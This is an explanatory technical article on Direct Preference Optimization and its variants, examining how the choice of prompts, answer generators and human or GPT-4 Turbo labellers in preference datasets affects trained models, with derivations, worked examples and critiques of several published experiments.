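# How the source of preference data changes the results of DPO and related alignment methods

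## How preference pairs are made and what DPO does with them

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a large language model on comparisons between answers. Each comparison, called a preference pair, has a prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" (better) and the other "rejected" (worse). Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO has no scoring model, and the language model generates no answers during training, so all the information about which answers are better comes from the pairs.

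Developers can get those pairs by paying people to compare answers, having a stronger model compare them, or collecting votes from a website. The answers can come from almost anywhere. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that after the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, it took people until about the autumn to find data and settings that made the method work. He has worked on the open Olmo and Tülu models, and he thinks the choice among DPO and its many variants matters far less than the base model and the data.

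### From a pretrained model to preference training

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue both good and bad text. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant, which should recognise common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should not make them as often as the average programmer does.

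Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. This gets the model to answer questions instead of continuing them, but somebody has to write each example, and imitation doesn't directly teach the model which plausible answers to avoid. Preference training is a practical further step because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

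Preference training starts with two copies of the SFT model. Training updates one copy, the policy, and keeps the other, the reference model, frozen as a baseline for measuring how far the policy has moved.

In the textbook recipe, the SFT model also writes the answers. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Reddit TL;DR dataset, in which a public Reddit post serves as the prompt, a model writes candidate summaries, and annotators pick the one they prefer. Few DPO projects follow the recipe strictly, because reusing a public dataset is much cheaper than sampling and labelling new answers. Rafailov and colleagues themselves reused the TL;DR comparisons, whose summaries came from a different but similarly trained model.

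### Four choices behind every dataset

Building a preference dataset involves choosing where the prompts come from, who or what writes the answers (the generators), who or what decides which answer is better (the labeller), and which pairs to keep. Three public datasets that recur in this literature differ widely in these choices. According to Lambert, UltraFeedback (2023) was the first prominent open preference dataset with AI-made labels. Anthropic's HH-RLHF covers helpful and harmless dialogue. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) draws on Reddit discussions.

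| Dataset | Prompts | Generators | Labeller | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Instructions from existing public collections | Four models per prompt, from a mixed pool of weaker and stronger ones | GPT-4, which scores each answer | Commonly the top-scored answer against one of the other three, picked at random |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers' conversations with an assistant | Mainly one developer's language model | Crowdworkers | One pair at the end of each of about 170,000 dialogues |
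| SHP | Questions and requests posted on Reddit | Reddit users | Reddit users' votes | Pairs in which the comment with more votes is not the older one |

The SHP rule deals with a bias in the votes. An early comment has more time to collect votes, so a high count may only mean that more people saw it. If a later comment has overtaken an earlier one, readers probably liked it better.

The source of the answers also matters. In UltraFeedback, the two answers in a pair usually come from different models, so the label partly reflects which model wrote each answer and that model's typical length and formatting. The two answers in an HH-RLHF pair come from largely the same source and tend to differ less. People wrote all the SHP answers, so a policy trained on them learns from comparisons between texts it might rarely produce.

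Dataset names can hide these differences, so two experiments "on UltraFeedback" may share only their prompts. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dataset with "ultrafeedback" in its name. The dataset keeps UltraFeedback's prompts, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself generated the answers, and a reward model (a model trained to give answers a numerical score that predicts preference) labelled them.

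### From a reward to a loss

The derivation of DPO begins with an assumption about the labeller. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward. The probability that the labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

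When two answers have equal rewards, the labeller picks each one half the time. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the labeller picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time.

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the labels under this assumption and then train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

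The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. Beta ($\beta$) sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange answers for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

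This objective has an exact solution. The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, so it can go inside the same average as the reward. After some rearranging, the whole objective becomes a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, namely the reference model with every answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled to sum to 1. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore that distribution:

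$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is far too many to compute. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a label in terms of two language models. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and asking for the parameters that make the observed labels most likely, gives the DPO loss. Let $\rho(y)$ be an answer's log-ratio: the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability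 under the reference model. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

It takes four lines in Lambert's code. The quantity $\beta\,\rho(y)$ is the implicit reward of an answer. The reward margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, which are the pairs where the implicit reward ranks the two answers as the labeller did.

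Suppose beta is 0.1. At the start, the policy and the reference model are the same network, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. After some training, the chosen answer's log-ratio is +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model. The rejected answer's log-ratio is −3, which makes it about a twentieth as likely as under the reference model. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, the margin is 0.5, and the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.474. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.5 means a 62% chance that the labeller prefers the chosen answer.

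Beta sets how far the policy must move from the reference model to reach a given margin. At a beta of 0.5, a difference of 1 between the log-ratios would have produced the same margin as the difference of 5 here. A large beta therefore keeps the policy near the reference model.

DPO weights the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each training step, by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. For this pair the weight has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.38, while a wrongly ranked pair would have a weight above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

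The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 also give a loss of 0.474, even though both answers have become less likely. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the chosen answer's probability.

### Measuring the trained model

Reward margin and reward accuracy show how closely the policy fits the labels. To find out whether its answers have improved, researchers turn to separate tests, and five of them come up repeatedly in the experiments on preference data:

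- MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions on which an AI judge, a language model prompted to assess answers, gives each reply a score from 1 to 10.
- AlpacaEval 2 reports how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts, and its length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for the advantage that longer answers enjoy.
- IFEval checks by program whether answers obey verifiable instructions, such as a minimum number of words.
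- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems with a single correct final answer.
- AdvBench is a list of harmful requests, which researchers use to compute an attack success rate, the share of requests that a model answers harmfully.

The original DPO experiments already showed a need for length control. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which summary was better, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they switched to a prompt that also asked about concision.

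Scores from AI judges also depend on which judge is used. Yang and colleagues replaced their AlpacaEval 2 judge partway through their work because its provider had withdrawn it. Their training method had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% under the old judge and 34.0% under the new one. Average answer length also differed between the two results, so the change of judge may not explain the whole increase. Even so, comparing win rates across papers is risky.

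### When DPO matches RLHF, and how a fixed dataset breaks the match

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as a different way to optimize the RLHF objective. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give four conditions under which the two methods perform equally well: the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model, preference data is unlimited, the reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy can represent the optimal policy. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. DPO has the advantage when only the reward model is too limited, because it does not use that model.

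Most real datasets have one label per pair. Suppose that 62 of 100 labellers would prefer the chosen answer in the worked example. With all 100 labels in the data, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.5, which is the true reward difference. With only one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the margin is limited only by when training ends and by the parameters that this pair shares with others. The loss of a reward model trained on the same single label also keeps falling as its margin grows, but the second stage of RLHF still applies the KL penalty to answers that the policy writes.

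Close calls like this are common. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from DPO with summaries from PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, two people judging the same comparison agreed 65% of the time.

Yang and colleagues focus instead on the reference model, which they argue can make DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives. By the closed-form solution above, the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected answer under the optimal RLHF policy equals the gap under the reference model plus the reward difference divided by beta. Suppose the reference model puts the log-probability of the chosen answer 10 below that of the rejected one, the true reward difference is 0.5 and beta is 0.1. The reward term adds only 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the optimal policy still puts the chosen answer 5 below. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF pursue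 the same objective if and only if the optimal RLHF policy does not put the chosen answer below the rejected one for any pair in the data.

Their example of a bad case matters regardless of what one thinks of the theorem. The pair just described can reach a loss of 0.474 and count as correct in the reward accuracy while the policy is still about 150 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one. This can happen because the implicit reward measures improvement over the reference model, and a policy that starts from a poor reference model can improve a great deal and still give bad answers.

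The "if and only if" is harder to accept. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues grant that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever answer the optimal policy favours. They attribute the difference to DPO's loss, which pushes the gap towards infinity, whereas RLHF stops at a finite value. But that push comes from one-sided labels, and it acts equally on pairs that satisfy their condition. It disappears with unlimited labels, which is why the result of Shi and colleagues needs no condition on the reference model.

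Yang and colleagues also estimated that their condition fails for 45.5% of pairs, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a beta of 0.1. The reward correction averaged 0.20, while the reference model's gaps had a standard deviation of 46.69. At that beta, 0.20 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, and a Bradley-Terry labeller would then pick the better answer 50.5% of the time. Either the labels are nearly random or, more plausibly, the reward scores in this calculation are not on the Bradley-Terry scale. The 45.5% is probably best read as the share of pairs in which the reference model gives the chosen answer the lower probability. When Yang and colleagues deliberately worsened the reference model, that share and the share of pairs failing their condition differed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

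They damaged the model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and then ran DPO on the remaining pairs with their labels intact. The length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their own variant, which requires a larger margin on each pair, reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% from the same starting points. They report no DPO run from an undamaged reference model under the same judge, so it is unknown how much the damage lowered DPO's win rates. Still, the large difference between the two losses suggests that plain DPO works poorly when the model has learned from poor answers before preference training.

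The mix of pairs can do harm even when every label is reliable. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so raising the probability of one answer also shifts the probabilities of others. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that under this constraint DPO produces the closest approximation to the true reward that the policy can express, where "closest" depends on how many comparisons the dataset holds for each pair of answers.

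Their smallest example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it cannot make A more likely without making B less likely. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where each answer has a probability of one third. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises $\theta$, because A is better than C. With a beta of 2 and only A–C pairs, the formula gives $\theta = 0.5$. The probability of A rises to 51% and that of B, the best answer, falls to 19%. The average reward drops from 2 to about 1.88, even with unlimited data from a labeller who fits the theory perfectly. If most of the comparisons were between A and B instead, DPO would lower $\theta$ and B would become more likely.

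A toy model with one parameter exaggerates the problem, and it can't be used to estimate how severe the problem will be in a model with billions of parameters. It does show that changing the rule for which pairs to keep can change the trained model, even when the labels and answers stay the same.

DPO can also need more comparisons than RLHF to reach the same accuracy. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ out of $d$ features of an answer. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error shrinks no faster than in proportion to $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity achieves roughly $(k \log d)/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these rates differ by a factor of about 14 in RLHF's favour, ignoring constants. This advantage requires the true reward to depend on few features, which is plausible for some tasks but unproven for most.

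Borrowed data also creates a mismatch, because the standard recipe samples both answers from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues did not have access to the model that generated the answers in HH-RLHF. They therefore fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the chosen answers and used the result as the reference model, so that it might plausibly produce the answers in the data. This narrows the mismatch but does not settle coverage, meaning how well the answers in the data represent those a good policy would give.

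### Where developers use DPO in 2026

DPO is still used, mostly as one of several training stages. *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) describes Arabic-centric models of 8 and 70 billion parameters that were trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then preference training. The preference training used both DPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers to a prompt relative to one another. Lambert reports that Olmo 3, which he worked on, used DPO after SFT on texts that include the model's written-out reasoning, and that SmolLM 3 did the same.

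Lambert describes other developers' methods from their published accounts. Nvidia combined DPO with a related loss in a single stage when training Nemotron 3, using data scored by a reward model. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a length-normalised form of DPO on data partly updated to reflect the current model, then applied a final round of reinforcement learning. According to Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI offers DPO to customers for fine-tuning its GPT-4.1 models.

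The most capable models rarely appear in such lists. Lambert hypothesizes that this is because DPO produces a solid model with little engineering, while labs with larger teams can get higher peak performance from other methods. He thinks DPO is best suited to recipes that draw training data from many different teacher models. He says most current DPO runs get their labels from a strong model instead of from people, and he thinks AI feedback works just as well.

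## Human labels against GPT-4 Turbo labels on the same answers

Lambert's view that AI feedback works just as well as human feedback is hard to check with most public datasets, because datasets with different labellers usually have different prompts and answers too. A fair comparison needs human and AI labels on the same answers. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) made this comparison in *The Paradox of Preference*. They expected DPO to do better with human labels than with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, but it did better with GPT-4 Turbo's. They published the finding at a workshop for negative results.

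They reported four more surprising results. The amount of preference data made no difference, and neither did the quality of the labels. DPO showed no overfitting, and a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels did no better than the original when they added noise. Their tables support some of these findings much better than others.

### The pairs and the starting model

The answers come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) took about 5,240 conversations from the spring of 2023, along with the visitors' votes. They had 32 language models, including GPT-4 Turbo, choose between the same two answers, so every pair has both a human label and a GPT-4 Turbo label.

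The people in this comparison were volunteers, and nobody trained them or checked what they knew. A volunteer knows what they wanted from their own prompt but may not be able to tell whether a piece of code runs.

The two training sets differ only on pairs where the labellers disagree, so any difference between the trained models has to come from those pairs. If the labellers disagreed on 30% of pairs, about 1,570 would differ between the sets and the other 3,670 would be identical.

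Devanathan and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, which they call their SFT model and say they chose partly for its high rank on MT-Bench. But Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *ZEPHYR*, had trained the released Zephyr-7B with DPO, using no human annotation. If Devanathan and colleagues used that release, their "SFT" baseline had already been trained with DPO on AI preferences.

They trained for two or three passes through the data with a beta of 0.1 and batches of 16 pairs, for a total of 650 to 1,000 updates. GPT-4 then rated the trained model's MT-Bench replies, giving one rating for each of the 160 turns. They report mean scores over four runs. One training run cost $140 to $190, and they say they did not tune beta in every experiment because of the expense.

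### What the voters and GPT-4 Turbo reward

Li and colleagues broke human and GPT-4 Turbo preferences down into properties of the answers. People were less sensitive to errors, favoured answers that supported their own stance, and clearly disliked it when a model admitted its limits. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences depended more on correctness, clarity and harmlessness.

Later measurements of Arena votes fit most of this. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), the traits that votes encouraged most were structured formatting, with a strength of 0.17, verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). Acknowledging limits or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05, the same as refusing to answer. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) finds that, when judging Arena answers, GPT-4 Turbo differs from people most on length, then on creativity and engagement, then on bold text. The paper finds no significant difference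 on language quality or consistency.

AI judges also differ from one another. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), the win-rate advantage of answers that fulfil a sensitive request instead of refusing it was about four percentage points lower with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge than with people, while other models were closer to people. Results for GPT-4 Turbo's labels therefore may not apply to AI labels in general.

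These differences also affect evaluation. GPT-4 scores MT-Bench, so a policy that has learned GPT-4 Turbo's preferences from its training labels will probably have an advantage there. Li and colleagues measured how large such an advantage can be by steering models towards the properties a judge favoured, or towards those it favoured least. MT-Bench scores shifted by up to 0.59 points.

### IPO and cDPO

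Besides DPO, Devanathan and colleagues trained with two of its many variants, each of which changes the loss to fix a particular weakness.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) addresses a problem with one-sided labels, which let the DPO loss keep falling as the margin grows. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if answer A beats answer B in every recorded comparison, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy under DPO then gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta. This can happen even when people disagree about which answer is better. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen labellers will all pick A about half the time.

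IPO replaces the open-ended push with a target. In the notation of the DPO loss, where $\rho(y)$ is an answer's log-ratio, the IPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

At a beta of 0.1, the target is a difference of 5 between the two log-ratios. The earlier worked example, with the chosen answer at +2 and the rejected one at −3, has exactly this difference, so IPO would not widen the gap further, while DPO would. The reward margin is beta times the difference, so its target is 0.5 whatever the beta.

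Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems and left language models to future work. In one problem, the reference model gives answers A and B equal probability, and A always beats B. DPO drives the probability of A to 100% at any beta, while IPO brings it to 62% with a beta of 1 and 99.3% with a beta of 0.1. Another problem has three answers and one label for each pair, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. DPO put all the probability on A at every beta they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when beta was large.

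Conservative DPO (cDPO) deals with wrong labels. It assumes that each label is wrong with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and mixes the losses for the two possible labels accordingly. With $m$ for the reward margin,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

DPO weights a pair's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin, and cDPO only subtracts a constant, giving $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the weight reaches zero at a margin of about 2.9, where the implicit reward gives the label a 95% chance of being correct. Beyond that point cDPO reduces the margin, which stops the policy from becoming too sure of any label.

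cDPO does much less to limit the effect of a label that the policy's ranking strongly contradicts. Suppose a pair is mislabelled and the policy ranks it correctly, giving the label a margin of −3. DPO gives that pair a weight of 0.95 and cDPO gives it 0.90, so the wrong label affects training almost as much as it does under DPO.

### The headline scores

| Training | GPT-4 Turbo labels | Arena votes |
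|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.753 | 6.753 |
| DPO | 6.994 | 6.722 |
| IPO | 5.125 | 5.484 |

With DPO, the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels scored 0.272 points higher than the model trained on human votes, which scored slightly below the starting model. With IPO, the model trained on human votes scored higher, but both models were far worse than the starting model. Only the DPO result therefore supports the claim that AI labels work better.

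A difference of 0.272 in the average of 160 ratings is about 44 points in total. Eleven answers going from a 4 to an 8 would account for it.

Devanathan and colleagues suggest that the voters may have lacked expertise, particularly in coding. GPT-4 rated the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo labels higher in four areas: coding, extraction, reasoning and humanities. One pair of answers printed in the paper shows how the judge affects the scores. The question asks for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. Both models correctly work out $100, $90 and $90, but add them up to $270 instead of $280. GPT-4 gave 6 points to the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo labels, which named the books in each line of the sum, and 4 points to the model trained on votes, which wrote only the figures. Since both answers were equally wrong, the extra points went to presentation. Devanathan and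 colleagues cite the lower-scoring answer as an example of incomplete or redundant output from the human-label model.

We can't tell from one example how often this happened. As a better safeguard, Devanathan and colleagues had people compare the two DPO models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels 63 times and the model trained on human votes 46 times, with 51 ties. The model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels did at least as well in every area except roleplay.

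This result agrees with the MT-Bench scores, and GPT-4's preferences cannot explain it, but it is weak evidence. By a simple sign test, two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 63 to 46 about 13% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the 160 comparisons include two answers from each conversation and so are not independent.

### Flipping half the labels

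Devanathan and colleagues also trained on labels they had deliberately corrupted by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a given share of the pairs, which they call flip noise. At 50%, each label is effectively random and gives the policy no information about what GPT-4 Turbo preferred.

DPO scored 7.081 with these coin-toss labels, higher than the 6.994 it scored with GPT-4 Turbo's real labels and 0.328 above the starting model.

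Perhaps chance can move an average of four runs by 0.3 points, or perhaps DPO on these answers changes the model in a way that GPT-4 scores more highly, whichever answer in each pair is labeled "chosen". In either case, the experiment can hardly measure label quality. Replacing human labels with GPT-4 Turbo's also changes fewer labels than flipping half of them, provided the two agree more often than not. If flipping half the labels did no visible damage, the smaller change is unlikely to have caused a gain of 0.272.

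Devanathan and colleagues interpret the lack of damage as evidence that label quality does not affect performance. They suggest that an uneven mix of topics in the training data may have skewed the results. They count 1,336 Arena pairs that match MT-Bench's writing questions and only 39 that match its science questions, although the benchmark gives both areas equal weight. This imbalance might well obscure the effect of adding more data, but it does not explain the coin-toss result well, because random labels are uninformative on every topic.

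### What tuning beta changed

All the scores so far come from a beta of 0.1. Devanathan and colleagues also tried eleven values between 0.001 and 0.9 for a few of their settings. On the full set of votes, the best beta raised DPO's score from 6.722 to 7.184 and IPO's from 5.484 to 7.113.

IPO's failure therefore had little to do with the labels. Over that range of beta, the IPO target for the difference between log-ratios falls from 500 to about 0.6, so the eleven settings train the model to change by very different amounts. With a suitable beta, IPO came within 0.07 points of DPO.

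The tuned DPO model trained on votes also beats the headline model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, by 0.19 points. That doesn't establish that votes are better, because Devanathan and colleagues never tuned beta for GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and that model might have gained as much or more. Some of the improvement from tuning may also be luck. The researchers set aside no validation examples from the Arena data, so they presumably picked the beta with the highest MT-Bench score, and the highest of eleven noisy scores tends to be too high. Luck could explain part of DPO's gain of 0.46 points, but it could not plausibly account for IPO's gain of 1.6 points.

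The main gap of 0.272 is therefore smaller than the effect of a setting that Devanathan and colleagues tuned for only one of the two labellers.

### Flip noise on UltraFeedback and Reddit votes

Devanathan and colleagues repeated the flip test on two much larger datasets. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. From SHP, the dataset of Reddit comments and votes, they kept 100,000 pairs where one comment's score was more than twice the other's. The starting model again scored 6.753.

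| Labels flipped | SHP, DPO | SHP, cDPO | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.441 | 6.441 | 7.225 | 7.225 |
| 5% | 6.453 | 6.425 | 6.872 | 6.484 |
| 25% | 6.272 | 5.963 | 6.691 | 6.050 |
| 50% | 6.244 | 6.403 | 6.403 | 6.325 |
| 75% | 5.664 | 5.616 | 5.928 | 5.797 |

(The paper has the same DPO scores for the middle row in two places, once under 25% and once under 20%, so one of the two headings must be a mistake.)

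On UltraFeedback, DPO got worse with every increase in label noise. Five scores would fall in that order by chance once in 120 times. By the middle row, the model scored below its starting point, and with three quarters of GPT-4's labels flipped, it had lost 1.3 points. The SHP scores also fell, apart from a negligible rise at 5%. These results contradict the abstract's statement that label quality and performance are uncorrelated. That statement describes the small Arena dataset, where the test was too insensitive to detect a relationship.

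Without any flipping, DPO on SHP's Reddit votes scored 6.441 on MT-Bench, 0.31 points worse than no preference training, while DPO on UltraFeedback's AI labels gained 0.47. The difference can't be attributed to the human labels alone, because Reddit users also wrote the answers in SHP, and its prompts come from forums on subjects such as baking, engineering and legal advice, whereas MT-Bench includes coding, mathematics and text extraction.

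The row with 50% of labels flipped keeps the prompts and answers but removes the information in the labels, so it roughly separates their effects. On SHP, training with these random labels lowered the score to 6.244, about half a point below the start. With the real votes, the score was 0.2 higher, at 6.441. On UltraFeedback, random labels lowered the score to 6.403, and with the real labels it was 0.82 higher. The comparison is crude because scores vary a lot for no apparent reason, but it suggests that the Reddit votes helped a little and that most of the harm came from training on those comments at all.

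The table is also the main evidence on cDPO. With noise added, cDPO scored below DPO in seven of eight comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. On the Arena votes with 5% of labels flipped and beta tuned, the two scored about the same, 7.063 for cDPO and 7.078 for DPO. Devanathan and colleagues conclude that cDPO is no better than DPO under flip noise. They suggest that the noise may have been too slight to separate the methods or of a kind that cDPO cannot handle.

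The setting of $\varepsilon$ may matter more. If it had matched the true noise rate, then at 50% noise every pair would have had zero weight from the first step, and the policy would have stayed unchanged at its score of 6.753. The reported scores are 6.325 and 6.403, so $\varepsilon$ almost certainly had some other value in that row. The table shows that cDPO offers no protection when its assumed error rate is wrong, but leaves open how it performs with the right rate at the higher noise levels.

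### Data volume and overfitting

To test the effect of volume, Devanathan and colleagues trained on random portions of each dataset.

| Share of data | Arena votes, DPO (tuned) | Arena votes, IPO (tuned) | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, IPO | SHP, DPO | SHP, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.184 | 7.113 | 7.225 | 6.813 | 6.441 | 6.200 |
| 75% | 7.038 | 6.981 | 7.419 | 5.853 | 6.438 | 6.469 |
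| 50% | 7.181 | 6.722 | 7.306 | 6.756 | 6.244 | 6.466 |
| 25% | 6.959 | 6.878 | 7.384 | 6.344 | 6.122 | 6.419 |

On UltraFeedback, DPO scored 7.384 with about 15,000 pairs and 7.225 with all 61,000, with no clear trend in between. It did as well with half the Arena votes as with all of them. On SHP, by contrast, its score rose steadily with the amount of data, by 0.32 points in all, but never reached the starting model's 6.753. The UltraFeedback results are the most useful for someone with a budget for labels, because by 15,000 pairs this model had already reached the point where more pairs of the same kind brought no measurable gain.

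The IPO column for UltraFeedback is a reason to be cautious about all these numbers. Removing a quarter of the data lowers the score by almost a full point, and removing another quarter brings it almost all the way back. Data volume can't plausibly explain this pattern. Either IPO was unstable at that beta or the scores are much noisier than their three decimal places suggest.

The finding on overfitting has the weakest support. Devanathan and colleagues scored checkpoints saved during training and report no overfitting with either set of labels. In their error analysis, they acknowledge that their method may have been too insensitive to detect it, that 5,240 pairs may be too few, and that two or three passes may be too short. Tunstall and colleagues had seen overfitting after a single pass over different data.

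MT-Bench also doesn't directly measure the overfitting that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe, in which the policy follows its labels to the extreme and ignores the reference model. The score can stay steady while this happens, at least for a while. Detecting it would require tracking the log-ratios during training.

### Which negative results survive

The result on data volume holds for UltraFeedback, where four training sets of very different sizes gave similar scores. A limited version of the result on cDPO also holds, since the form that Devanathan and colleagues used repeatedly failed to help. Their own test on UltraFeedback contradicts the claim that label quality is irrelevant. IPO's poor results were largely due to the value of beta.

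Devanathan and colleagues expected human labels to have an advantage, but found none in either GPT-4's ratings or the blind comparison by people. This is a real negative result for volunteers' votes on 5,240 pairs. The claim that GPT-4 Turbo's labels produce a better model depends on a gap that random labels also produced and that tuning beta for one labeller was enough to reverse. Settling the question would require beta tuned for both labellers, a judge unrelated to either, and many more pairs on which the labellers disagree. Larger comparisons of labellers have since supplied some of this.

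## Paid raters, AI judges and users as labellers

The experiment on Arena votes compared two labellers on about 5,240 pairs. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used far more data but had less control over what differed between datasets. They used DPO to train a separate copy of the same model, Tülu 2 13B after supervised fine-tuning, on each of 14 preference datasets. People had labelled six of the datasets, language models had labelled another six, and two came from votes on public websites.

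### Fourteen datasets, one starting model

The researchers tested each trained model on 11 benchmarks, grouped into factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall score is the average of the six groups. Because safety matters a great deal here, the last column below averages only the other five.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Average | Average without safety |
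|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, scored by aspect | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 | 54.8 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 | 53.9 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| StackExchange | Website votes | 500,000 | 57.8 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 version | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 | 50.4 |
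| SHP-2 | Website votes | 500,000 | 56.9 | 50.2 |
| None (starting model) | – | – | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human version | People | 9,686 | 56.2 | 49.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Visitors' votes | 20,465 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Visitors' votes | 34,269 | 51.5 | 50.2 |

Three more small datasets, PRM800k, Capybara and Orca, scored between 56.9 and 57.2.

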